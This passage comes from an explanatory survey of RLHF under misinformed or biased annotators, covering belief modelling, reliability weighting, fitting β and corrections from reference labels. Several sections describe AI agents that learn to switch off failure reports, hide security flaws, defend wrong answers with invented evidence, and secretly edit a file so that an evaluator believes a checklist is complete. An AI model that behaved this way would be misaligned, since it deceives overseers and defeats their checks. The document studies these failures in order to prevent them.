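Making annotators more suspicious works here, and whenever trying the installation is truly best, which is the case if it succeeds more than a third of the time. But suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time and the annotator's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is now the best policy, with a return of 1, but it leaves a log that looks like a hidden failure, so the annotator believes its return is −4.4. Trying the installation and reporting failures has an actual and believed return of −2.5, and trying with reports off has a slightly lower believed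 return, about −2.9. The trained agent therefore shows overjustification by attempting an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the annotator than a log they distrust.

If the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy. An agent that stops produces the suspicious log every time, while one that tries with reports off produces it only when the installation fails. Otherwise the annotator sees a success, so trying with reports off always looks better than stopping.

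An annotator's trust can cause problems too. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, while a failure always does. Success has a reward of 5 and failure a reward of -1. The agent can also produce a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but this reduces the reward by r because the annotator would rather not read it. If half of the attempts succeed and r = 1, the best policy is to install the program without the detailed log. But an agent that does nothing also leaves no message, and it never risks a visible failure. If the annotator thinks the chance that no message means success is above 30%, training teaches the agent to skip the installation. Below 30%, it teaches the agent to produce the detailed log.

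Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated annotator's choices. The trained policies changed at the calculated thresholds, except for four settings in the example with detailed logs.

### Annotators with only a few minutes

The simulated annotator behaved exactly as the theory assumes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. The researchers then compared these verdicts with known answers.

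After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones still passed the tests participants wrote.

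These participants could see the whole answer but lacked the time and understanding to judge it correctly. In the equation above, J_obs rose because E⁺ rose, while J stayed much the same. The size of the effect probably depends on how well the training reward tracks correctness. If the reward catches most wrong answers, a model gains less from persuasion. These figures may therefore not apply to current models, which developers often train on mathematics and code with automatic checks.

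Lang and Forré also describe an experiment with a simulated evaluator. A language model edited a file without the evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that a checklist was complete.

### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

A developer who knew an annotator's beliefs exactly could fit a reward model so that the believed returns, not the actual ones, explain the labels. But this may still not identify what the annotator values. According to Lang and colleagues, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant and any element of

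ker B ∩ im Γ,

which they call the ambiguity. B is the table of all the annotator's beliefs, and it turns actual returns into believed ones. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under each of the annotator's beliefs, and so leaves all the labels the same. Γ adds up the rewards for individual situations into the return for a whole course of events, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that can arise in this way. The ambiguity therefore consists of the changes in value that fit this additive structure but don't affect the labels. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the returns as fully as they would if the annotator saw everything.

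The ambiguity remains in the graphics driver example. When the second program installs successfully, the log looks the same whether failure reports were on or off. Suppose the annotator thinks both equally likely and values this log at 11. A success may be worth 11 in both cases, or it may be worth 21 with reports off and 1 with reports on. Both possibilities average 11, so no comparison of logs can distinguish them. A system that adopted the second would learn to switch reports off, even with a correct belief model.

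The ambiguity does vanish in the example where successes are normally silent. The annotator is unsure only whether a silent log means the agent succeeded or stopped early. Other logs are unambiguous, and one can infer the value of stopping early from them. For instance, one can take the value of a visible failure and remove the penalty for failing, which one can also infer from other logs. Suppose stopping early is worth 1, and an annotator who is 90% sure of success values the silent log at 5.5. If v is the value of a silent success, then 0.9v + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so v = 6.

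Lang and colleagues also ran simulations in which the learning system knew the annotator's beliefs. They chose four settings in which ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy, and the system with the belief model found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, which used the same numbers as the table above, it still learned to switch off failure reports. The ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, where the system found the best policy by luck.

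Using a correct model of annotators' beliefs can even lead to a worse policy. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions fit the labels but lead to policies worse than the one that looks best to annotators. A developer therefore has to check for remaining ambiguity or choose cautiously among the return functions that fit.

No developer will know an annotator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the ambiguity vanishes, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns:

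error in returns ≤ ρ × size of the true returns × Q,

where ρ limits the error in the beliefs and Q depends on the true beliefs and the structure of the environment. Halving ρ halves the bound, but Q can be large if the annotator's beliefs barely distinguish one outcome from another.

A developer's mistake about an annotator's beliefs can distort the inferred values more when those beliefs differ little from one log to another. Suppose an annotator values a finished job at 10 more than an unfinished one. If they are 90% sure that a job is finished after a long log and 10% sure after a short one, they value the long log at 8 more than the short one. A developer who mistakes the 90% for 95% will infer that finishing is worth 8/0.85, or about 9.4. If the annotator's figures are instead 52% and 48%, they value the long log at only 0.4 more. A developer who mistakes the 52% for 57% will infer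 that finishing is worth 0.4/0.09, or about 4.4.

### From whole histories to features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their model of belief is unrealistic. It assumes that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states inside a computer, when they actually think about a few things that matter to them, such as whether the program works.

Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, meaning properties of the AI's behaviour that the annotator cares about. Each feature has a value to the annotator, a true strength (how far it is really present) and a believed strength (how far the annotator thinks it is present). Then

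actual return = sum of (value × true strength),

annotator's score = sum of (value × believed strength).

This version also covers annotators who see everything but don't understand it. Its main results assume that annotators give scores, which are simpler to work with than comparisons.

Suppose that working code is worth 2 to an annotator and a security flaw is worth −5. The developer doesn't know these values, but does know which features each program has and which ones the annotator noticed. Both programs below work and both have a flaw, but the annotator misses the flaw in program A:

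| Program | What the annotator believes | Annotator's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works | 2 | −3 |
| B | It works but has a flaw | −3 | −3 |

The score for A shows that working code is worth 2. The score for B must then be 2 plus the value of a flaw, so a flaw is worth −5. Program A really has a flaw, so the developer can now rescore it as 2 − 5 = −3 without asking the annotator to look at it again.

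Without program B, the developer would know only that working code is worth 2. Values of −5, 0 and 5 for a flaw would all fit the score for A equally well. Lang and Forré point out that a system could then infer a return function that rewards security flaws.

An ordinary reward model trained on both programs would be fitted to a score of 2 for one flawed program and −3 for the other. It could fit both scores by learning to penalize a flaw only if it is easy to spot, and training would then reward hiding flaws.

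A belief model is complete if the annotator's scores leave no ambiguity about the actual returns. This holds whenever the true strengths of the features in any possible output are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the cases the annotator scored. In the example, program A's true strengths equal program B's believed ones.

When this condition holds, a few scores can be enough to determine someone's values. Lang and Forré imagine a child, Alice, whose enjoyment of a story depends on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitably varied stories give four equations with four unknowns. Solving them shows that she likes non-linear storytelling and scariness and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. If the developer already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three of the stories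 would be enough.

So annotators don't have to judge every case correctly, but they must sometimes believe that each feature that matters is present. If they never recognise a certain kind of security flaw, their scores contain no information about how bad it is. A better model of their beliefs can't supply that information unless the developer already knows something about how the flaw's value relates to other values. This is a serious limit for AI systems whose work people can't follow at all.

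### When the annotator's features are unknown

In practice, nobody has a list of the features an annotator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore propose a weaker requirement, which they call covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the actual returns and the annotator's scores for any values the other allows. If a developer's model covers the annotator's true belief model and is complete, the developer can infer the correct returns without knowing the true model.

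A covering model can represent more possibilities than the true one, so it may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré give an example with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The annotator wants the hand to press the button but watches from below, so they can't tell the two rows apart. If the developer's model lets the same press have different values in mirror-image scenes, it could reward the press in one scene and penalise it equally in the other without changing the annotator's scores. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that the scene's orientation doesn't matter. Without that assumption, the model still covers the annotator's true model but can't identify the returns.

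A useful belief model must also be easier to specify than the values themselves. A model whose only feature is "goodness" would fit any annotator, but the developer would have to know how good every output is before using the model.

### Using a language model's internal features

Lang and Forré propose getting the features from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The method has three steps:

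1. Give the model what the annotator saw, and record its activations.
2. Find weights for those activations that predict the annotator's scores.
3. Give the model the full record of what the AI did, and apply the same weights to the new activations.

In the robot hand case, the model would first see only the video from the annotators' camera. If its activations indicated that the hand was probably holding the ball, the annotators' high scores would lead to a positive weight on holding the ball. When the model was then given the full state of the simulation, its activations should indicate that the hand was empty, and the score should fall.

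This requires a linear translation from the model's activations to the features people care about. Lang and Forré cite some evidence for such translations from work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. The translation must exist and match what the annotator believes, but the developer doesn't need to find it.

The method is most plausible when the annotator's only problem is missing information. It is then almost ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model is given only the information the annotator had. Developers could try this fairly easily, and it removes one obvious source of error. An ordinary reward model given more information than the annotator can learn to reward the facts that misled them.

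The problem is harder when annotators see the evidence but misunderstand it, because a capable model may detect the flaw they missed. The activations in the first step would then represent what happened rather than what the annotator believed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

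Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model might imitate a mistaken person in its answers while its activations still represent the truth, and researchers have sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activations when its answer was false. On the other hand, Lang and Forré cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations also helped predict people's brain activity during the same task. An earlier version of a model may be less capable than the current one without having the same blind spots as a person.

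Comparisons raise a further difficulty because they determine scores only up to an added constant. This is normally harmless, but weights that add the same constant to every score in the second step might add different amounts in the third, which could change the ranking. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and they leave it to experiments to show how much this matters. They suggest testing the method first on simulated annotators whose features and beliefs the researchers know.

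Developers don't know in advance what real annotators believe, but they can partly check whether a model covers those beliefs, because beliefs are often easier to check than values. For example, a developer can ask annotators whether they think a program has a security flaw and compare their answers with the belief model's predictions. Such checks are practical for flaws that someone has thought of, but less useful for the features nobody has named, which covering was supposed to handle.

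A belief model also relies on a normative assumption about which scores are mistakes. An annotator who gives a flawed program a score of 2 may have missed the flaw, or may have decided that it didn't matter in a throwaway script. If the developer wrongly assumes that they missed it, the corrected score of −3 overrides a considered judgement. The developer could use the withdrawal criterion to check a single label with the annotator, but the method is meant to correct many labels without asking.

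The method also can't correct an error that both the annotator and the foundation model miss. As an alternative to modelling beliefs, Lang and colleagues mention letting annotators question the AI about what it did. That would work only if developers could get truthful answers.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Annotators can also see correctly what an AI did but misjudge what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. An annotator who sees a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff may prefer it to a clip of the longer route. But if the trained car can't drive that precisely, learning from this preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

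Dandekar and colleagues therefore change what the Bradley-Terry formula compares. In their version, annotators judge each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would usually do in that situation. Annotators work out the advantage by assuming that the agent will behave as they expect after the action. So two annotators with the same values can give opposite labels because one expects a skilled agent and the other a clumsy one.

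Dandekar and colleagues define annotators' ideal beliefs about an agent as those that lead them to give the labels that produce the best policy training can achieve. These beliefs don't always assume that the agent will act perfectly. In one example, a safe action is worth nothing, while a risky one leads to a win or a loss of equal size. A perfect agent would always win after taking the risk, but if the trained agent will lose more than half the time, annotators should prefer the safe action.

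They also limit the damage that a mistaken belief can do. If the annotator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

loss in the trained policy's return ≤ δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the loss can be up to 100 times δ. The proof assumes that annotators make no random errors, that each comparison covers a single step, and that the trained policy obeys every label.

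To test the effect, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares that each cost 200. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, and the simulated annotator assumed a share that could be right or wrong. These are the average returns after training:

| Random moves the annotator assumed | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
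|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. But for an agent that made 10% of its moves at random, labels based on the assumption of a perfect agent worked better than labels based on the true figure. Larger errors in the assumption also didn't always do more harm. When half the agent's moves were random, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none. The results support the general idea that annotators should take account of an agent's limits, but they don't show that a more accurate belief always helps.

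Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability affect real people's labels. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car safely overtake another car, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

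People who saw the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who saw the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video.

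The analysis covered 46 people in each group, out of 259 who took part. Dandekar and colleagues excluded many for failing attention checks, and used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. The result may therefore not hold for less confident annotators. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. But participants' written comments suggest that their view of the car did change, since GPT-4 rated the comments from people who had seen the crash as less favourable to the car's driving.

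Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. Either could help annotators who expect too much or too little. But the ideal belief about the agent's abilities depends on what it will be able to do after training, which neither the annotators nor the developer can observe during labelling.

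## Estimating how far to trust each judgement

To use a belief model, a developer has to work out what annotators thought the AI had done. It may be enough instead to estimate each judgement's reliability, meaning how closely it can be expected to match the annotator's informed preference, and to weight it accordingly. The same person's reliability can vary between subjects and over time. A nurse may judge medical answers well and computer programs badly, and may miss an error at the end of a shift that they would have caught in the morning.

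| Reliability may depend on | For example | A developer could estimate it from |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | One person checks facts and another skims | How often annotators agree with one another |
| The kind of feedback | Comparing two drives is easier than steering the car | How well people pursue a goal that the developer assigns |
| The question | Few annotators can check a proof | What annotators know, or how long they take |
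| The single judgement | A choice matches a well-known fallacy | An AI judge's assessment of that choice |

### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It requires several annotators to answer the same questions. A simple version first treats the majority answer to each question as correct and scores annotators by how often they chose it. It then takes a new vote that gives more weight to annotators with higher scores, rescores everyone against the new answers, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

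Agreement can reveal accuracy if annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators who each choose between two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write e = 2a − 1 for an annotator with accuracy a, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Then

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = e₁ × e₂.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. The products of each pair's e values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her e, which is 0.64, so her e is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal.

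But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, with every answer reversed. This is the earlier problem of the minus signs, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that models that rank items from a crowd's comparisons also have it if they allow for annotators who answer backwards. Starting from the majority vote resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the majority is usually right.

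Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives the best weights for combining votes when errors are independent. An annotator with accuracy a gets a weight of

ln(a/(1 − a)).

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one annotator of the first kind outweighs five of the second. Someone who guesses gets zero. Someone who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote counts as evidence for the answer they rejected and is as informative as the vote of someone who is right 70% of the time. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* similarly concludes that feedback helps programs that learn by repeatedly comparing options, whether it tends to match the truth or oppose it.

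Li advises developers not to discard judges just because their accuracy is low. On one benchmark with known answers, Li combined the verdicts of 174 reward models and used half of the answers to calibrate the result. The log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.006 for the whole panel and 0.013 for the five most accurate models. But weighting judges by reliability made no difference on datasets of subjective preferences, perhaps because one judge can hardly be more accurate than another on a question with no agreed answer.

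Researchers have fitted the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model in two ways, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* sets side by side. One multiplies the gap in score by a number for each annotator, which acts as a personal rationality parameter (β) and can be negative. The other, which a 2013 algorithm called Crowd-BT uses, assumes that annotator k reports the model's preference with probability q and the opposite otherwise:

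P(k reports A over B) = qσ(gap) + (1 − q)σ(−gap).

The two models make different predictions about easy questions. As the gap in quality between the answers grows, an annotator with a positive personal β becomes almost certain to choose the better one, while an annotator with q = 0.8 still chooses the worse one 20% of the time.

Language model training now uses similar methods. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the model with those probabilities as weights. *Who can we trust?* (2026) applies the approach to panels of AI judges, estimating each judge's reliability and the ranking of the answers together from pairwise comparisons alone.

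### When the expert is the one who disagrees

Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy when annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten annotators each label the same 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, the better answer is obvious and everyone chooses it. In the other 40, one answer is confidently worded but contains an error that only one annotator, an expert, notices.

The majority vote is wrong on those 40 pairs. Measured against it, the nine ordinary annotators score 100% and the expert scores 60%, when their real accuracies are 60% and 100%. The method then gives the expert less weight in the next vote, gets the same answers, and stops. If the majority were wrong on 60 pairs, the expert's estimated accuracy would be 40%, and the method would start treating the expert's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

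The formula for agreement assumed that people make mistakes independently, which nine people who all trust a confident tone don't do. A developer can at least remove near-duplicate AI judges, as Li did by testing panels without several judges from the same model family, but it is harder to know which people share a bias.

The same difficulty affects methods that weight pairs of answers rather than people. Huang, Zong and colleagues argue in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training treats pairs on which annotators strongly disagree just like pairs on which they are unanimous, so the model overfits to inconsistent labels. This criticism is fair if the disagreement comes from carelessness. But annotators may also disagree because only some of them noticed an error. If none of them noticed it, they may be unanimous, and a developer who trusts unanimous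 pairs more would then give the most weight to the errors that are hardest to notice.

One can go further and give every comparison its own weight. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave is

½ + (w − ½) × m,

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the fitted preferences agree with the label. At w = 1 the label passes on the true preference, at w = ½ it carries no information, and at w = 0 it reports the opposite. With one free weight per comparison, almost any scores can fit the data, because the developer can declare every awkward label to be a reversed one. The method therefore penalises departures from full reliability, and its guarantees require most comparisons to be reliable in the first place. In the earlier case where 70% of annotators preferred a confident wrong answer, the labels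 that fit worst would come from the 30% who caught the error.

### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

An outside standard avoids this circularity. People's choices normally reveal only the product of β and the gap in value, but a developer who assigns the goal knows the gap. If someone is told that outcome A is worth one point more than outcome B and chooses A 80% of the time, their β is ln 4, or about 1.39.

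*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) used this method to fit a separate β for each of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts, and decisions about when to stop a robot. Simulated people first answered five queries while pursuing each of four known goals. The system then inferred an unknown goal from five more answers. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the usual default of 1 and nearly as well as the true β.

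Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips and picks an option worth two points less than the alternative. Under the person's true values, that slip has a probability of 12% if the system assumes β = 1, but only about 0.005% if it assumes β = 5. At β = 5, a single slip therefore nearly rules out the person's true values. If the assumed β is too low, the system just learns less from each choice. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β.

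They also simulated people with systematic biases. The fitted β improved the results for short-sighted people and for people who attend mainly to the most intense moments of an experience, though often not as much as knowing the exact bias did. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist also varied between goals, so a value fitted on the practice goals transferred poorly.

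In a study, seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls, which made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, since a fitted β let it ask for comparisons when demonstrations were too noisy to be useful.

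Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this calibration requires people to adopt a goal someone else has given them, which may be difficult in other settings. The practice tasks must also resemble the real ones, because an annotator who reliably picks the shorter of two paths may do no better than chance at judging which of two proofs is sounder.

### What a change in β can correct

During training, each label adds a penalty of

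−ln σ(β × (score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)),

and the reward model looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty. As the first section explained, changing β for every label only rescales the scores. Changing it equally for all the labels on a single pair doesn't reverse the order of the two answers either, so when 70% of annotators prefer the wrong answer, it comes out ahead at any positive β.

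To reverse the order on that pair, a developer must give different values of β to different labels. Suppose three biased labels favour a wrong answer and one sound label favours the right one, and let d be the right answer's lead in score. The total penalty is

−ln σ(β_sound × d) − 3 ln σ(−β_biased × d).

Starting from d = 0, a small increase in d reduces the first term at a rate of β_sound/2 and raises the second at a rate of 3β_biased/2. The total has only one minimum, so the right answer ends up ahead only if the sound label's β is more than three times that of the biased ones:

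| β of the sound label | β of each biased label | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.64 |

In general, the ratio must exceed the number of biased labels per sound label. A biased label with a small positive β still counts a little in favour of the wrong answer.

Once β depends on which answer the annotator chose, it also no longer describes how people choose. Suppose β is 1 when the annotator chooses the right answer and 0.2 when they choose the wrong one, and the right answer leads by 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance of choosing the right answer and a 45% chance of choosing the wrong one, which add up to more than 100%. It is better to treat these values of β as weights.

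Lowering β for a whole question can still help indirectly, through what the reward model learns from other questions. Suppose annotators compare correct answers with incorrect ones, and 90% choose the correct answer on easy questions but only 30% do on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, 60% of all choices favour the correct answer, and a reward model that learns a single value for correctness fits a reward gap of 0.41 between correct and incorrect answers. Setting β to 0.1 on the hard questions raises the gap to 1.95, close to the 2.20 that the easy questions alone would give. This requires the reward model to treat errors on easy and hard questions alike. If it can distinguish errors that annotators notice from errors they miss, it can keep rewarding the ones they miss.

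In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley-Terry model according to how well they expect an annotator's feedback to match their true preferences, given the annotator's knowledge and judgement. According to Horter and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a judgement from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues found that the adjusted reward models gave more weight to features such as factual correctness than existing methods did. Horter and colleagues object that adjusting for difficulty alone also discounts annotators who got a difficult question right.

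### Using an AI judge to detect bias

Horter and colleagues therefore set β for each label, using an AI judge's estimate D of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice:

β = σ(k × (θ − D)).

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a label, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05. The first label therefore counts about 20 times as much as the second, when anything over 3 times would let it outweigh three such labels that disagree with it.

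That experiment used a dataset of multiple-choice problems covering 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each problem to two options, the least biased answer and the most biased one. They simulated the annotators by creating three labels that favoured the most biased answer for every one that favoured the least biased. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Another version of the same model served as the judge.

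The fine-tuned model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β. The researchers tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and all did about equally badly, as expected, because no fixed value can change the order of the answers' scores. Although 25% of the labels were sound, these models chose the unbiased answer far less often than that because policy training favours whichever answer scores higher, and the biased answer nearly always did. With five biased labels for each sound one, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%.

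A smaller experiment used 205 questions and ChatGPT 5.2 as the judge. In one comparison, a β that depended only on how likely the scenario was to provoke bias gave 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β. A β that depended on the chosen response gave 54.6%. A β that depends only on the scenario is the same for both answers to a question, so it cannot overturn the majority on that question.

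The method works only for biases that the judge can recognise. In the larger experiment, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected over 85% of the time. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point or less. Poor detection did not lower accuracy in these four cases, but the fixed-β models' accuracy was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

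For some biases, the judge was systematically wrong about which answer was more biased, so the researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find these cases and reverse its scores. They also used known answers to choose k and θ. After this calibration, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of new pairs. A developer with a judge this accurate could ask it for the labels directly, and it isn't clear how much the simulated annotators' choices contributed.

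Every problem had an answer that the researchers treated as correct, so the experiments tested how well the method recovers correct answers more than how well it recovers values. If annotators prefer warm replies to blunt ones, a judge would first have to decide whether that preference is a bias, and 20 labelled examples would teach it only the developer's opinion. That strengthens the earlier objection that the method is paternalistic.

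### Correcting errors with reference labels

A developer can measure how often doubtful labels are wrong and subtract the error, instead of giving them less weight. This requires reference labels, a small set of judgements accurate enough to check the rest against, such as the expert judgements and known answers described earlier.

Suppose annotators mark each answer 1 for approval or 0 for rejection. They approve wrong answers at a rate a and reject right ones at a rate b. A wrong answer's average label is then a, and a right answer's is 1 − b. The corrected reward

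(label − a)/(1 − a − b)

moves these averages to 0 and 1. If the reference labels show that a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the denominator is 0.6. An approval becomes 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejection becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Right answers get 1.17 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages 1. Wrong answers get 1.17 three times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this formula to an AI judge that decided from the final screenshot whether an agent had completed a computer task. They measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks for each operating system and trained agents separately for each system. Across three benchmarks, the agents' average success rate was 23.3% before this training, 30.8% after training on the judge's raw verdicts and 35.9% after training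 on the corrected rewards.

The correction's benefit is a little surprising. With a single a and b, the formula changes only the scale and starting point of the rewards, so the policy with the highest average approval also has the highest corrected reward. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that such changes don't affect this type of training in expectation. The gain may have come from how their training algorithm responded in practice to larger and sometimes negative rewards.

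The correction fails when a depends on style. Suppose annotators approve 50% of wrong answers with a confident tone but only 10% of plainly written ones. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both, the overall rate is still 0.3. Now compare a policy that writes confidently and is right 60% of the time with one that writes plainly and is right 70% of the time:

| Style | Actually right | Approved | Corrected with a = 0.3 | Corrected with the style's own a |
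|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 70% | 66% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The overall correction favours the confident policy, just as the raw approvals do. Training then produces more confident answers, and the true a drifts from 0.3 towards 0.5. Sumyk and Kosovan mention both problems, noting that error rates may vary with the type of task and may change as the agent improves.

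Separate rates for each style would fix the example, but they need more reference labels. With 100 wrong answers in the reference set, the standard error of an estimated a of 0.3 is about 4.6 percentage points. Ten styles would need 1,000 wrong answers for the same precision, and someone would have to identify the styles. The correction also amplifies noise when labels are only slightly better than guessing. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, it changes an approval to 5 and a rejection to −5.

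Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid having to name the styles. They assume that a developer has many labels from an AI judge and a smaller set of comparisons with both AI and human labels. Their version of direct preference optimisation trains the language model to minimise

loss on the AI labels − (loss on the AI labels − loss on the human labels),

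where the first term covers the large set and the terms in brackets cover the small one. The bracket estimates how far the AI labels mislead training.

For a simpler example, suppose the AI judge prefers longer responses in 70% of a large set of comparisons. In the small set, which people also judged, the AI prefers them 68% of the time and people 55%. The judge's bias is therefore about 13 points, and the corrected figure for the large set is 57%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge favours length. If the two sets contain different kinds of responses, Xia and colleagues reweight the small set to match the large one.

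The number of human labels needed depends on how often the judge disagrees with people. Xia and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from the small set grows with the square root of the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore halves that error. An unusual kind of mistake can still go uncorrected if the small set contains few examples of it.

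In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, the resulting model beat the reference responses 78.8% of the time at the lower of two randomness settings. Ordinary training on the mixed labels gave 65.0%, and training on all the original labels gave 80.4%. But random flips are noise, so these experiments provide little evidence about bias.

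Another, more realistic experiment used a small language model to provide the cheap labels and a larger one in place of human annotators. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. On dialogue, the corrected method won 79.1% of comparisons, against 72.3% for the plain mixture and 83.7% for training entirely on the larger model's labels. The larger model also judged the results, so the experiment measured how well the method recovered that model's preferences.

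Xia and colleagues treat reference labels from people as the truth, so these labels have the same limitation. If those people also miss the error in a confident answer, an AI judge that detected it would appear biased, and the correction would remove the judge's objection.

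## Helping annotators judge what they could not judge alone

Reweighting and subtraction cannot correct an error that the people who supply reference labels also miss, but a developer can make the error easier to see. OpenAI's researchers did this by drawing white lines into the robot hand's scene. They kept the same kind of annotator and the same reward model, but the lines changed what the annotators were able to judge.

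Evaluability is how well an annotator can judge a question under given conditions, such as a time limit, a set of tools or a camera angle. Reliability describes a judgement already made, whereas raising evaluability changes the conditions and therefore the judgement. In the earlier example, only 30% of annotators noticed the error in a confident answer. If every annotator received a page that refuted the error, perhaps 80% would notice it, and an ordinary majority vote would be right.

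Developers have four main ways to raise evaluability, each of which needs an assumption:

| What the developer changes | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Asks only questions people can answer | The easy questions cover everything that matters |
| Aims questions at values that earlier feedback left out | The developer can tell what is missing, and asking about it does not make people care more |
| Shows the consequences before asking | The predicted consequences are accurate enough, and the AI's wording cannot affect them |
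| Gives annotators an AI assistant | Annotators can tell good help from bad |

### Informing a preference or shaping it

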